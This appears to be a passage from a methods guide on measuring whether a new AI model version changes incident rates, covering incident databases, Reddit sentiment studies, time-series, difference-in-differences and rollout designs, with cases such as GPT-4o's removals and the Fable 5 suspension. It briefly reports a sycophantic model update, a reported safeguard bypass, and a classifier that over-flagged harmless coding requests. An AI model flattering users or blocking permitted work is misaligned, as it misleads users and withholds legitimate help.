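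**Incidents may be duplicated or merged.** *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor processes articles in four-day windows, although articles about the same incident can appear months or years apart. The monitor may therefore list one incident several times. If every incident appeared twice, the counts would be 24 and 60. The ratio would still be 2.0, but the interval would narrow to 1.25–3.21 without any new evidence. In practice, a famous model's incidents probably attract more follow-up articles, which would distort the ratio too.

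*Whose Risks Count?* describes a method for removing duplicate records. The method first merges records that share a news article or a database identifier. A language model then judges whether records with similar wording, dated within 45 days of each other, report the same incident. Uncertain matches stay separate because leaving a duplicate is better than losing an incident.

A comparison of versions also requires separate records for failures of the same kind that happen before and after a release. If one happens a week before and another a week after, merging their records removes an incident from the new version's count.

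The AI Incident Database can cause a similar undercount. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the database uses the term "variant" for an event with causes, harms and system characteristics similar to those of an incident already on file. If the new version repeats a known failure of the old one, the editors may file the repeat as a variant, and a count of only the main incidents would miss it.

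Databases also revise their old entries, so an investigator should save a dated copy before counting. The *Agent Incident Registry* froze its set of events on 5 September 2026 for its own analysis. A growing total is no evidence of growing risk, because editors can add old incidents. The AI Incident Database went from 759 incidents in September 2024 to 1,200 in October 2025, but people also used AI much more over that period, and the database's editors may have become better at finding cases.

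### What forum posts can add

No published study appears to have estimated how a change of model version affected the number of incidents involving a language model. Researchers have studied other outcomes around releases, including in a time-series study of GPT-5 that the next section covers. Forum posts are a tempting but poor substitute for incident counts, as a large study of Reddit posts illustrates.

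Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to find mentions of AI models and to classify each post about a single model as positive, neutral or negative. They compared equal periods before and after 35 releases. The periods ranged from 25 days for DeepSeek to 131 for xAI, depending on how often the company released models.

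In 17 of the 35 cases, the mix of sentiment shifted by more than chance would easily explain. Negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after GPT-5 and fell by 10.5 after Claude 4.

These figures measure opinion, not harm. Much of the anger about GPT-5 came from people who had lost access to GPT-4o, which they valued as a companion or had built into their work. After DeepSeek released R1, many negative posts were about errors and downtime caused by heavy demand. An investigator could count only the posts that describe a harm, but would still face three difficulties.

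Most posts don't identify the version. Of about 505,000 mentions of AI models, 41.5% named only the company and another 28.8% only the company and the product family, such as Claude. Only 7.6% gave the full name down to the size or variant, as in "Claude Sonnet 4.5". Even a full name doesn't identify a snapshot, and the previous sections showed that the model a user selects may not be the one that replies.

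The number of posts also changes far more than the number of faults plausibly could. Between equal periods before and after each release, posts about a single model rose from 119 to 2,253 for DeepSeek R1 and from 331 to 1,839 for Grok 3. For Claude 4 they rose from 1,058 to 3,128, while the negative share fell. The number of negative posts about Claude 4 must still have increased, unless fewer than about 16% of the earlier posts were negative, which would be far below Anthropic's usual share. Claude 4 would therefore have looked worse than its predecessors by number of complaints but better by share of complaints. Neither measure is an incident rate, because the number of posts is not the number of sessions.

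The third difficulty is choosing how long a period to compare. A shorter period leaves less time for other things to change but contains fewer posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues repeated their analysis with periods one-fifth as long, which left only 24 posts before DeepSeek R1 and 85 before Grok 3. If 40% of the 24 posts were negative, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 points, larger than the 16-point rise in negative posts that the researchers found for R1 over the full period. With 85 posts, it would be about 10 points.

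The study tracked the topics of posts as well as their sentiment. For these two releases, topic shifts over the short periods correlated weakly with the full results (0.28 and 0.34). At three-fifths of the full length, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.97. These calculations treat posts as independent, although the same people post repeatedly and discussions come in bursts.

Comparing longer periods makes it more likely that other causes affect the counts. Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release after which opinion clearly worsened, with negative posts up 6.4 points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the shift to two other events, a bug in Opus 4.1 at the end of August 2025 and a weekly usage limit that Anthropic announced before the release and introduced after it.

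The release was on 5 August, the day Anthropic's servers began to misroute some Sonnet 4 requests, so the count may also include complaints about that fault. Users were also watching for a decline. In one post from around the launch, a user urged others to save screenshots of the new model's output as proof for when Anthropic quietly made it worse.

In the 104 days after releasing Gemini 2.5, Google replaced the model itself (on 6 May), launched a batch of new products and changed what free users received. The researchers considered it unsafe to attribute the change in opinion to any single cause.

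## Choosing a comparison group or period

A rate ratio measures how much the incident rate changed after a release. To find out how much of that change the release caused, an investigator also needs to estimate what the rate would have been if everyone had stayed on the old version. Nobody can observe that rate, so each design substitutes an observable one, such as the rate in earlier weeks or among people who did not switch.

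A plain before-and-after comparison uses the earlier rate as it stands:

effect = rate after − rate before

Comparing incident rates before and after a model switch gives the new model's effect only if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose a shop uses an AI model to handle customer chats, and improper refunds were rising by 1 per 10,000 chats every week, from 10 in week 1 to 19 in week 10, because customers were sharing a trick for getting them. The shop switches models at the start of week 11, and the rate keeps rising at the same pace, to 29 in week 20. The average is 14.5 before the switch and 24.5 after it, a rate ratio of 1.69, although the new model made no difference.

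### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by estimating the earlier trend and extending it past the switch. The usual tool is a segmented regression, which fits one straight line before the change and another after it:

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × *D*ₜ + β₃ × (*t* − *T*) × *D*ₜ + error

Here *Y*ₜ is the incident rate in week *t*, and *T* is the first week of the new version. *D*ₜ is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The four coefficients are:

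- β₀, the starting level
- β₁, the weekly trend under the old version
- β₂, the immediate jump at the switch
- β₃, the change in the trend afterwards

The estimated effect in week *t* is β₂ + β₃ × (*t* − *T*). For the shop's steadily rising refunds, the regression would give β₁ = 1 and β₂ = β₃ = 0, which is correct.

The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the new model. If the Christmas rush starts in the same week as the new model, the regression will attribute the effect of the rush to the model. A longer series from before the switch gives a more certain estimate of the trend, but it can't separate the effects of two changes that start together.

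When incidents are rare, it is better to model counts than rates. A Poisson regression predicts the logarithm of the expected count from the same four terms plus the logarithm of the number of sessions. The exponential of β₂ is then the rate ratio at the moment of the switch. If the release took several days to reach everyone, the investigator can leave those days out or replace *D*ₜ with the exposure share. Ordinary formulas give confidence intervals that are too narrow when bad days tend to follow bad days, so the analysis should allow for this correlation.

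Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Large Language Lovers*, with OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the change. They collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 75,000 members who discuss their romantic AI companions, mostly on ChatGPT. They used a published word list to score each text for valence (how pleasant its words are) and dominance (how much control they express). They averaged the scores for each day and also calculated each topic's share of that day's texts.

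| Daily series | Slope before GPT-5 | Slope after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | +0.00017 | −0.00033 |
| Dominance | +0.00004 | −0.00015 |
| Share of texts reacting to model changes and limits | +0.00004 | +0.000896 |

The word list scores run from 0 to 1, so these slopes are small. After 100 days, average valence would be 0.05 lower than if the old trend had continued. The share of texts about model changes would have grown by about 9 percentage points over the same period, on top of a jump at the release. Posts sharing creative prompts and pictures fell by roughly 0.7 standard deviations.

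Lee and colleagues found only a small immediate change in sentiment, but concluded that GPT-5 had shifted the community towards more negative and disempowered discussion. They call the jump in talk about model changes "not causal" in itself, but treat it as a sign that the update probably caused the other shifts too. There are three reasons to be more cautious about this conclusion.

First, the slopes come without confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much chance contributed.

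Second, the sample changes over time. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts from a list, and the team used the lists of highest-scoring and newest posts. They collected the data between October and December 2025, so the earlier months probably contain mostly high-scoring posts, while the last weeks also include ordinary ones. If popular posts are more cheerful, average valence would fall towards the end of the series even if nobody's mood had changed. The team also searched for more posts by the same users, which may have filled part of the gap.

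The third problem is that OpenAI made other changes after 7 August. It soon restored GPT-4o for some users, and in September it began moving sensitive conversations to other models. We would expect a small jump followed by a steady decline if some of the trouble came later. The discussion topics also suggest this. Of the 283 threads that reacted to model changes and limits, 62 were about companions responding differently after a model change, while 187 were about refusals, guardrails and automatic rerouting. The threads about rerouting were also the most negative. Refusals can come from a model's training as well as from filters, but rerouting is part of the deployment. A second break in the regression, in late September, would have helped to separate the effects of the model change from those of rerouting.

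This study, like the one of Reddit posts around 35 releases, measures opinion rather than harm. Some survey respondents preferred the new model, and one said that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

### When the old version comes back

A single switch can coincide with many other events. If the old version later returns, a rival explanation has to start and stop on the same dates. The estimate compares the period under the new version with the average of the periods on either side:

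effect = rate under new version − (first rate under old version + second rate under old version) / 2

Suppose the shop has 10 improper refunds per 10,000 chats in its first month, 22 in the second, when it tries a new model, and 14 in the third, when it returns to the old one. A before-and-after comparison of the first two months gives an effect of 22 − 10 = 12. The reversal design compares the second month with the average of the first and third, which gives 22 − 12 = 10 and removes a background rise of 2 a month. This works only if the background trend is steady and the two old-version periods are equally far from the middle one.

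Using the incident rate after a rollback as a comparison also requires that the new version's effect end when the old version is restored. Customers who learned a refund trick while the new model was in use may keep trying it, which would make the rate after the rollback too high and the estimated effect too low.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, so it looks like an ideal case. The dates come from OpenAI's announcements, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studies the #keep4o protests, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

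| Date | What OpenAI did | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launched GPT-4o, which stayed ChatGPT's default model for 451 days | ChatGPT users |
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 | ChatGPT users |
| Later in August 2025 | Brought GPT-4o back after protests | Paying subscribers only |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with two weeks' notice | People who still chose it |
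| 17 February 2026 | Removed the alias chatgpt-4o-latest from the API | Developers who used the ChatGPT version |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended the last access in ChatGPT | Business, enterprise and education customers using it in custom GPTs |

In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-4o missed signs of crisis more often than GPT-5-mini. If GPT-4o itself caused missed crises in ChatGPT, they should have become rarer when it was withdrawn, more common among paying subscribers when it returned, and rarer again in February. A change in the news or the season would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

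In practice, the case is much harder to interpret because the return was partial and the people who went back to GPT-4o chose to do so, often because they were attached to it. GPT-4o's replacement was also different in the two removals. In August users moved to GPT-5, but by the second removal most usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI (2026).

By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. If they sent about 0.1% of all requests, and GPT-4o had three times the incident rate of its successor, retiring it would have lowered ChatGPT's overall incident rate by just 0.2%. An investigator would have to count incidents among those users separately, which only OpenAI could do.

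The timing of the return also depended on the outcome, because OpenAI restored the model in response to user complaints. Things might have improved anyway, as they might for a shop that switches models after a terrible month. The same doubt applies to the rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, though OpenAI had internal data that made it confident of the cause.

The uneven timetable also provides comparison groups. Free users lost GPT-4o in August and never got it back, so they could show what would have happened to paying subscribers if the model had not returned. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers who used custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) kept the model seven weeks longer than everyone else. These groups differ in many ways, but they were at least exposed to the same news over the same weeks.

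Researchers can't fill the gap now by replaying old conversations. Wu notes that OpenAI has not published a dated snapshot of the later version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and that the newest fixed snapshot dates from November 2024.

### When everyone switches at once

Often a provider moves all of its users to the new version on the same day, leaving no group on the old one for comparison. For such cases, *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes comparing people who use the model for different tasks, because a new model rarely improves equally at everything. The paper is about whether better models make people use a product more, but the idea could also apply to incidents.

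The method first gives each task category a quality score under each version, from human raters or a model acting as a judge. It then calculates how good the model is at the tasks that each person actually does:

*Q* = sum over tasks of (person's share of use on the task × model's score on the task)

Next, it subtracts the average *Q* of all users on the same version, which removes anything that affected everyone on that version equally, such as an advertising campaign. A regression then relates the remainder to whether the person was active that week, controlling for version, week, subscription and the person's earlier level of use.

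The shares of use come from a period before the new version and stay fixed. Otherwise, someone who started coding more because the new model codes well would look like a long-time heavy coder, and the effect of quality on behaviour would be mixed up with the effect of behaviour on quality.

Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data covering 100,000 users, 26 weeks and three model versions. He set the true effect at 1.0 on the log-odds of being active, and the method estimated it at 0.81 to 0.88. The estimate fell to 0.62 when he used current task shares instead of fixed ones, and to 0.63 when he left out the model version. When he shuffled the quality scores among users, the effect disappeared, as it should.

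The shortfall arises because a few weeks of use don't fully reflect what someone does with the model. Tribbia corrected for this by dividing the estimate by 0.861, the correlation between people's task shares in different periods, which gave 1.017 (95% interval 0.915 to 1.109). The correction worked less well for session length, where it raised the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459 when the true value was 0.4. For the risk of leaving the product, the uncorrected estimate was already too large, and the correction increased it further.

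These tests show that the arithmetic works if, after the adjustments, people who do different tasks would otherwise have behaved alike. Synthetic data can't show whether that assumption holds for real coders and novelists, and Tribbia has not yet applied the method to a real product.

The method is also weak for attributing a change to a new version, because it mostly compares a lasting difference between coding and writing rather than the effect of the update. In his data, the score for coding rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the score for creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. Someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on writing would go from a *Q* of 3.36 to 4.28, while someone with the opposite habits would go from 2.93 to 3.90. The coder scores higher both before and after the update, and the gap between the two barely changes.

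An incident investigator can compare how much two kinds of error changed after a model switch, rather than how common each one is. Suppose a shop switches to a new model that tests show is worse at refund disputes but no worse at delivery questions. If improper refunds triple after the switch while wrong answers about deliveries stay flat, a general explanation such as a surge of new customers becomes less likely. The comparison assumes that both error rates would have changed similarly without the switch. If a trick for getting refunds spread online that week, improper refunds would rise and delivery errors would not, even under the old model.

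### Difference-in-differences

A group that did not switch at all provides a better comparison. Difference-in-differences subtracts its change from the change in the group that did:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose a second shop uses the same assistant but stays on the old snapshot. Over the weeks when the first shop's rate rises from 10 to 30 improper refunds per 10,000 chats, the second shop's rises from 8 to 14 because of Christmas. The new model's estimated effect is therefore 14 improper refunds per 10,000 chats, the first shop's rise of 20 minus the second shop's rise of 6.

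The two shops can have different refund rates, but the comparison assumes that without the switch both rates would have changed by the same amount or by the same factor. If Christmas adds 6 refunds per 10,000 chats at both shops, the first shop's rate would have risen from 10 to 16 without the new model, and the rate ratio is 30 / 16 = 1.9. If Christmas multiplies both rates by 1.75, the first shop's rate would have risen to 17.5, and the ratio is 30 / 17.5 = 1.7. An investigator should choose between these assumptions before seeing the results, and check which one fitted the two shops better in earlier weeks.

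The most complete example for an AI model is Hua's study of the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

#### A withdrawal that users did not choose

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company would have to disable the model for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. A script that Willison (2026) was running to test access succeeded at 9:57 pm and failed at 9:59 pm, with an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

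The government lifted the controls on 30 June and the model came back on 1 July, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported. So for 19 days nobody could use Fable 5, whether or not they preferred it.

The Fable 5 suspension is unusually informative because it did not depend on developers' skill, their projects or the difficulty of their current task, all of which influence their choice of model. The decision stemmed from the government's concern about a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. A rival explanation would need a cause that affected only Fable 5 users, started on 12 June and ended on 1 July.

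The same suspension would be a weaker natural experiment for cybersecurity incidents. The government withdrew the model because it feared such incidents, so the timing was not independent of them. Publicity about the safeguards may also have changed how many people tried to get around them.

#### The data and the regression

Hua used GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project. The owner or another authorised person accepts a proposal by merging it. Claude Code can add a line that names the model, so some public pull requests record which version helped to write them.

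The affected group was 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who had named Opus 4.8 between 26 May and 15 July but never Fable 5. The two groups had similar merge rates before the release, with 92.7% of the affected group's pull requests merged within a week, against 91.5% in a sample of the comparison group.

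Fable 5's share of the affected group's pull requests was 82.3% in the first three days, 0.9% during the suspension and 26.9% in the two weeks after it returned. During the suspension most of them moved to Opus 4.8, which had scored lower on coding benchmarks. The regression was:

*Y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δ₀ × P0 + δ₁ × P1 + δ₃ × P3 + error

*Y*ᵢₜ is 1 if developer *i* opened a pull request on day *t* and somebody merged it within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The other terms do the following work:

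- αᵢ is a separate baseline for each developer. It removes lasting differences between people, such as skill or a habit of merging everything.
- γₜ is a separate effect for each calendar day. It removes anything that affected both groups that day, such as a weekend or an outage at GitHub.
- P0, P1 and P3 are 1 for the affected group's pull requests before the release, during the first three days of access and after the return. The suspension is the missing phase, P2, so the regression compares every other phase with it.

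The effect of access is the average of δ₁ and δ₃. This estimate combines difference-in-differences with a reversal, because the affected group gained the model, lost it and regained it. The coefficient δ₀ is a placebo test. It should be close to zero if the two groups were moving in parallel, because the affected group had no Fable 5 either before the release or during the suspension.

Comparing models without developer baselines can be misleading. Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August and found that those naming Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those naming Fable 5. Among pull requests from the same developer and project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which chance could easily explain. The pooled gap mostly reflected which developers preferred which model.

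#### What the suspension changed

| Measure | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days, with access compared with suspension | +1.4 (−1.4 to +4.3) |
| Merged within 1 hour | 0.0 (−5.8 to +5.8) |
| Closed without merging | −0.5 (−3.0 to +2.1) |
| Reverted within 30 days of merging | 0.0 (−0.4 to +0.4) |
| Placebo: before release compared with suspension | −2.6 (−6.2 to +1.1) |

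Access to Fable 5 made no clear difference to the merge rate, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 4 points. Fable 5's share of pull requests averaged 54 points higher in the two phases with access than during the suspension. Dividing the 1.4-point effect of access by 0.54 therefore gives an estimated effect of 2.7 points for a pull request that used the model (−2.6 to +8.0). This is the earlier correction for partial exposure, applied to a difference instead of a ratio. It is approximate, because a third of the affected group's pull requests after access returned came from Claude but named no model, most of them from one developer.

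The placebo result is only weak evidence of parallel trends. Its interval includes zero, but the estimate of −2.6 is larger in magnitude than the effect the study was trying to measure, and the interval is also compatible with a drift of up to 6 points between the groups when neither had the new model. A real effect of 1 or 2 points would be hard to distinguish from drift of that size.

The merge rate was also a poor measure for detecting an effect. About 92% of the affected group's pull requests were already being merged, so the rate could rise by only about 8 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of the merges were by the developer who had written the pull request, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows mainly that the developer considered the work finished. Hua suggests that the developers mostly gave Claude tasks that the older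 model could already do.

The model's return was not a clean reversal either, because the same model came back in a different deployment. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging and sent them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could also use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July. Hua notes the allowance, the American holiday on 4 July and the launch of another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, but not the classifier. The classifier may have helped keep use at 26.9%, though the usage limit would have done so too.

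#### What a flat productivity result says about incidents

The study is very weak evidence that switching between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made no difference to safety, because a merge rate describes typical work and incidents are rare. A model could write code that developers merge just as often as another model's but that deletes a customer's data once in every 10,000 changes.

Reverts are closer to incidents, since a revert means developers wanted to undo a change. But only 17 of the affected group's 5,878 merged pull requests were reverted, or 0.3%. The interval around no difference was ±0.4 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself, so the rate could have doubled without the study detecting it. Reliably detecting a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% would take about 7,800 merged pull requests on each version, even if all were independent. Hua also collected reverts only for the affected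 group's projects and counted every comparison pull request as not reverted, so the comparison group provides no information about reverts.

Detecting a doubling would be far harder for the chatbot in the previous section, which has 0.3 reported incidents per million sessions. It would take about 78 million sessions on each version.

Failed automated checks, the tests and builds that GitHub runs on a proposed change, are much more common. During the suspension study, the failure rate was 6.4 points higher when Fable 5 was available (0.1 to 12.8). This is weak evidence against the model because it comes from a sample of the affected developers with no comparison group, and the failure rate ranged from 8% to 40% between phases. Hua reports it only as a supplement. Still, it suggests that a measure closer to failure can point in a different direction from a productivity measure.

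#### Upgrades that developers chose

Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five Anthropic upgrades in 2026 and compared their pull requests in the week before and the week after. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The interval is narrower than the one for the suspension because there were more developers, but the design is weaker because the developers chose whether to switch.

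The choice of comparison group can determine whether a model release appears to have an effect. After the release of Opus 5, the share of pull requests with a failed check seemed to fall from 22.8% to 11.0%. The drop came from a change in who was opening pull requests, and it disappeared when the study compared each developer with themselves.

The other case is the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the same day Anthropic instructed Claude Code to be brief. The merge rate fell by 4.1 points among developers who switched and by 8.5 points among those who stayed on Sonnet 4.6. After adjustment for the calendar, the switchers' change was 5.4 points better. Because the brevity instruction reached both groups, the comparison removes its effect if it hurt both models equally. Only 27 developers stayed on Sonnet 4.6, and the interval for the 5.4-point difference is −4.5 to +15.4, so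 the figure does not show that Opus 4.7 was better. However, a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to Opus 4.7 a fall that also occurred among developers who stayed on Sonnet 4.6.

### Staged rollouts and held-back users

Difference-in-differences has to assume that the groups would have changed in parallel. A provider can make that assumption unnecessary by choosing at random who gets the new version first. In a staged rollout, it might switch a random 10% of users on Monday, another 40% a week later and the rest a week after that. Until the last stage, the users who are waiting form a comparison group. A held-back group works the same way for longer: a random share of users keeps the old version after everyone else has moved. The estimate is then simply:

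rate ratio = incident rate of the new-version group / incident rate of the old-version group, over the same days

When a provider randomly assigns users to the old or new model version, Christmas, a news story or a change in a shop's refund policy affects both groups alike, as in any randomised trial. Partial access to GPT-4o wasn't random, because it depended on who paid. If a provider switches paying customers first, an investigator has to use difference-in-differences instead.

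The new model also must not affect the comparison group. Suppose the shop randomly sends half its chats to a new model that attempts many more improper refunds, and the same employee approves refunds for both models. If the extra work makes her careless, she will let through more of the old model's attempts too. This raises the old model's rate, so the rate ratio understates the harm.

A randomised rollout could have answered several of the open questions. If OpenAI had kept a random tenth of ChatGPT users on GPT-4o in August 2025, it could have compared harms under GPT-4o and its replacement during the same weeks of protest. Users would still have known which model they had, so their complaints would not have been a fair measure, but reviewers who did not know the version could have scored a sample of conversations. The result would also have been limited by the outcome OpenAI chose to measure,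 as its A/B test of the sycophantic update showed.

Rare incidents are a problem even for this design. The chatbot that had 50 million sessions in three months would have had 0.3 incidents per million under its old version. A held-back group of 1% would have half a million sessions and an expected 0.15 incidents, so most such groups would have none, whichever version was safer. Holding back half of the users would raise the expected number to 7.5, which is still few. A 1% group is more useful for frequent problems. At the shop's rate of 10 improper refunds per 10,000 chats, half a million sessions would produce about 500.

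Firms have reasons to avoid keeping a group of users on the old model. Tribbia, drawing on a 2026 review of industry practice by Sigerson and colleagues, lists the engineering work, the cost of keeping an old model running and the loss from withholding a better product. Support staff also have to deal with users who have different experiences of the same product. According to the review, companies usually reserve long-term held-back groups for the most important changes.

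Safety also limits which comparison groups a company can use. If it believes the old version is dangerous, it can't reasonably keep a random group of people on it to get a better estimate. If it believes the new version might be dangerous, it has good reason to release it slowly, but also to stop at the first sign of harm, before there are enough incidents for a reliable estimate. In the second case, a staged rollout is better than a permanent held-back group because it limits how many people use the new version while the company is still learning about it.

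A business that buys access to models can sometimes run the experiment itself. While the provider still serves both snapshots, the shop could send each new chat to one of them at random, record which, and have someone check the refunds without knowing which model approved them. The shop's rules and staff would then be the same for both versions. A busy shop might need only a few weeks to collect the 7,800 chats per version needed to detect a rise from 10 to 30 improper refunds per 10,000.

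## Separating the model from other changes made at the same time

A randomised rollout removes the effects of the season and the news, but it can't separate two changes that reach the same people at the same time. If the shop gives half its customers a new model with a rewritten system prompt, comparing the two halves measures the combined effect of both changes. Tribbia also lists marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal demand as things that change around a launch, and all of these can affect who uses a product and what they use it for.

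### When the prompt changed too

Suppose a company switches its chatbot's model and rewrites the system prompt on the same day, and incidents rise from 2 to 8 per million sessions. The company then tests the two combinations its customers never used: the old model with the new prompt, and the new model with the old prompt.

| Incidents per million sessions | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
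| Old model | 2 | 2 |
| New model | 3 | 8 |

The rise is 6, and the model's share of it depends on the order of counting. Changing the model first takes the rate from 2 to 3, so the model accounts for 1 and the prompt for the other 5. Changing the prompt first leaves the rate at 2, so the prompt accounts for nothing and the model for all 6. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the two changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present:

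interaction = 8 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 5

If the new model and the new prompt hadn't interacted, the rate would have been 3. The extra 5 incidents need both changes, so any rule for dividing them is a convention. A common one, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over the possible orders of the changes and attributes 3.5 to the model and 2.5 to the prompt. These shares add up to the total increase of 6, but neither equals the drop from undoing that change alone. Restoring the old model would lower the rate by 6, and restoring the old prompt would lower it by 5. A successful rollback of the model therefore doesn't show that the prompt was harmless.

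An honest report gives all four rates and explains that the new model alone added 1 incident per million, the new prompt alone added none, and the two together added 6, so undoing either change would remove most of the harm. Without all four rates, the model's provider can truthfully say that the model added 1, measured with the old prompt, and the prompt's author can truthfully say that the model added 6, measured with the new prompt.

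The report also needs an interval for the interaction, which is less certain than any of the four rates. With 10 million sessions in each cell, the counts would be 20, 20, 30 and 80. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of their sum, or 24 incidents, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 7.4 around the interaction of 5 per million. With 1 million sessions in each cell, the interval would run from about −2.6 to 12.6. Few companies can collect enough sessions on combinations they don't want to sell, so replaying risky conversations under all four combinations is usually more practical.

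Interactions between model and prompt are common because businesses adjust a prompt until it works with the model they have. Suppose the shop's old model tended to refuse refunds, so the staff added the line "when in doubt, side with the customer". A new model that follows instructions more closely may grant almost every request. If the provider swaps the model behind an alias, improper refunds jump even though only the weights changed. Had the shop also rewritten its prompt, improper refunds might not have risen. An investigator should therefore test the new model with both the old prompt and one adapted to it. If the rise disappears with the adapted prompt, the cause was the mismatch between the new model and the old prompt, and the remaining question is who should have checked for it.

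### When the rules changed too

Companies often tighten their rules when they release a new model or soon after, as OpenAI did when it began rerouting sensitive conversations a few weeks after launching GPT-5. A restriction can reduce incidents while increasing complaints, so the new model may look safer than it is in incident counts and worse than it is on forums.

The best way to measure the effect of a restriction alone is to find one introduced without a new model. Replika is an app where users talk to a companion character, which about half of them treat as a romantic partner. In early February 2023, the company stopped the characters from taking part in erotic roleplay. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man whose companion of three years suddenly began to rebuff him.

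For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names.

| Measure | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental-health terms, such as "I feel alone" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
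| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of posts with mental-health terms rose fivefold, but there were only 4 such posts before the change, so the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.8 to 13.7. The number of these posts per day rose twentyfold, because the communities also became four times as busy. Neither figure is a rate per user. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious mental-health effects, 34 explicitly described a struggle, and 32 blamed it on changes to Replika.

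The study also checked whether negative posts would have become more common anyway. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points. Around another Replika update, in June 2023, the share fell by 4 points. That comparison is weaker because the communities may still have been recovering from the spring.

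In February 2023, Replika introduced a restriction that upset many users, but it is unclear whether the model stayed the same. Motherboard, a technology news site, described the change as one to the app's filters. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a podcast interview, Replika's founder said she was testing an update that would upgrade all of the company's language models, for paying and free users alike. When she returned about a week later to discuss the outcry, she attributed the restriction to new safety features and also said the company was moving users to larger models.

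The complaints are also consistent with a change that went beyond erotic roleplay. Only subscribers had access to that feature, but De Freitas and colleagues note that free users also reported changes in their chatbots' personalities. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artists memorial* reported complaints that conversations had become worse outside an erotic context. The new filters may have interfered with ordinary conversation, or some users may have received a new model in the same weeks.

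Replika's users had reacted badly to new models before. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) found that they called the sadness that followed a language-model update "Post-update Blues". It could last from a few hours to a couple of months, and some users seemed to grieve as if they had lost a close friend. The February posts therefore can't show how much distress a restriction would cause without a model change.

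De Freitas and colleagues call their Reddit analysis correlational and followed it with a two-by-two experiment. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update that either made the companion cold or left it the same. Some in each group also read that they could go back to the original. Participants then rated how much they would mourn the original companion.

| Average mourning score | No option to go back | Option to go back |
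|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion became cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option lowered mourning by 11.7 points after a cold update and raised it by 7.7 points when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. Averaged over both conditions, the option had no significant effect (p = 0.449), so looking only at this average would miss an interaction of about −19 points. The experiment shows that a colder companion can cause distress in an imagined scenario, whether the coldness comes from a filter or from new weights.

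A more recent restriction is harder to evaluate. Character.AI, a platform where people chat with user-created characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations starting 25 November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that enforcement is weak because minors can sign up with a false age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users of companion chatbots supported limits for minors but described a sudden, total restriction as the loss of a way to cope.

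No published study appears to have measured whether the ban reduced harm. Counting incidents by registered age would be misleading, because incidents on minors' accounts would fall almost to zero while harm to a 16-year-old posing as an adult would add to the adult rate. If the company released a new model that same winter, a rise in the adult rate could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

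### When the users or their tasks changed

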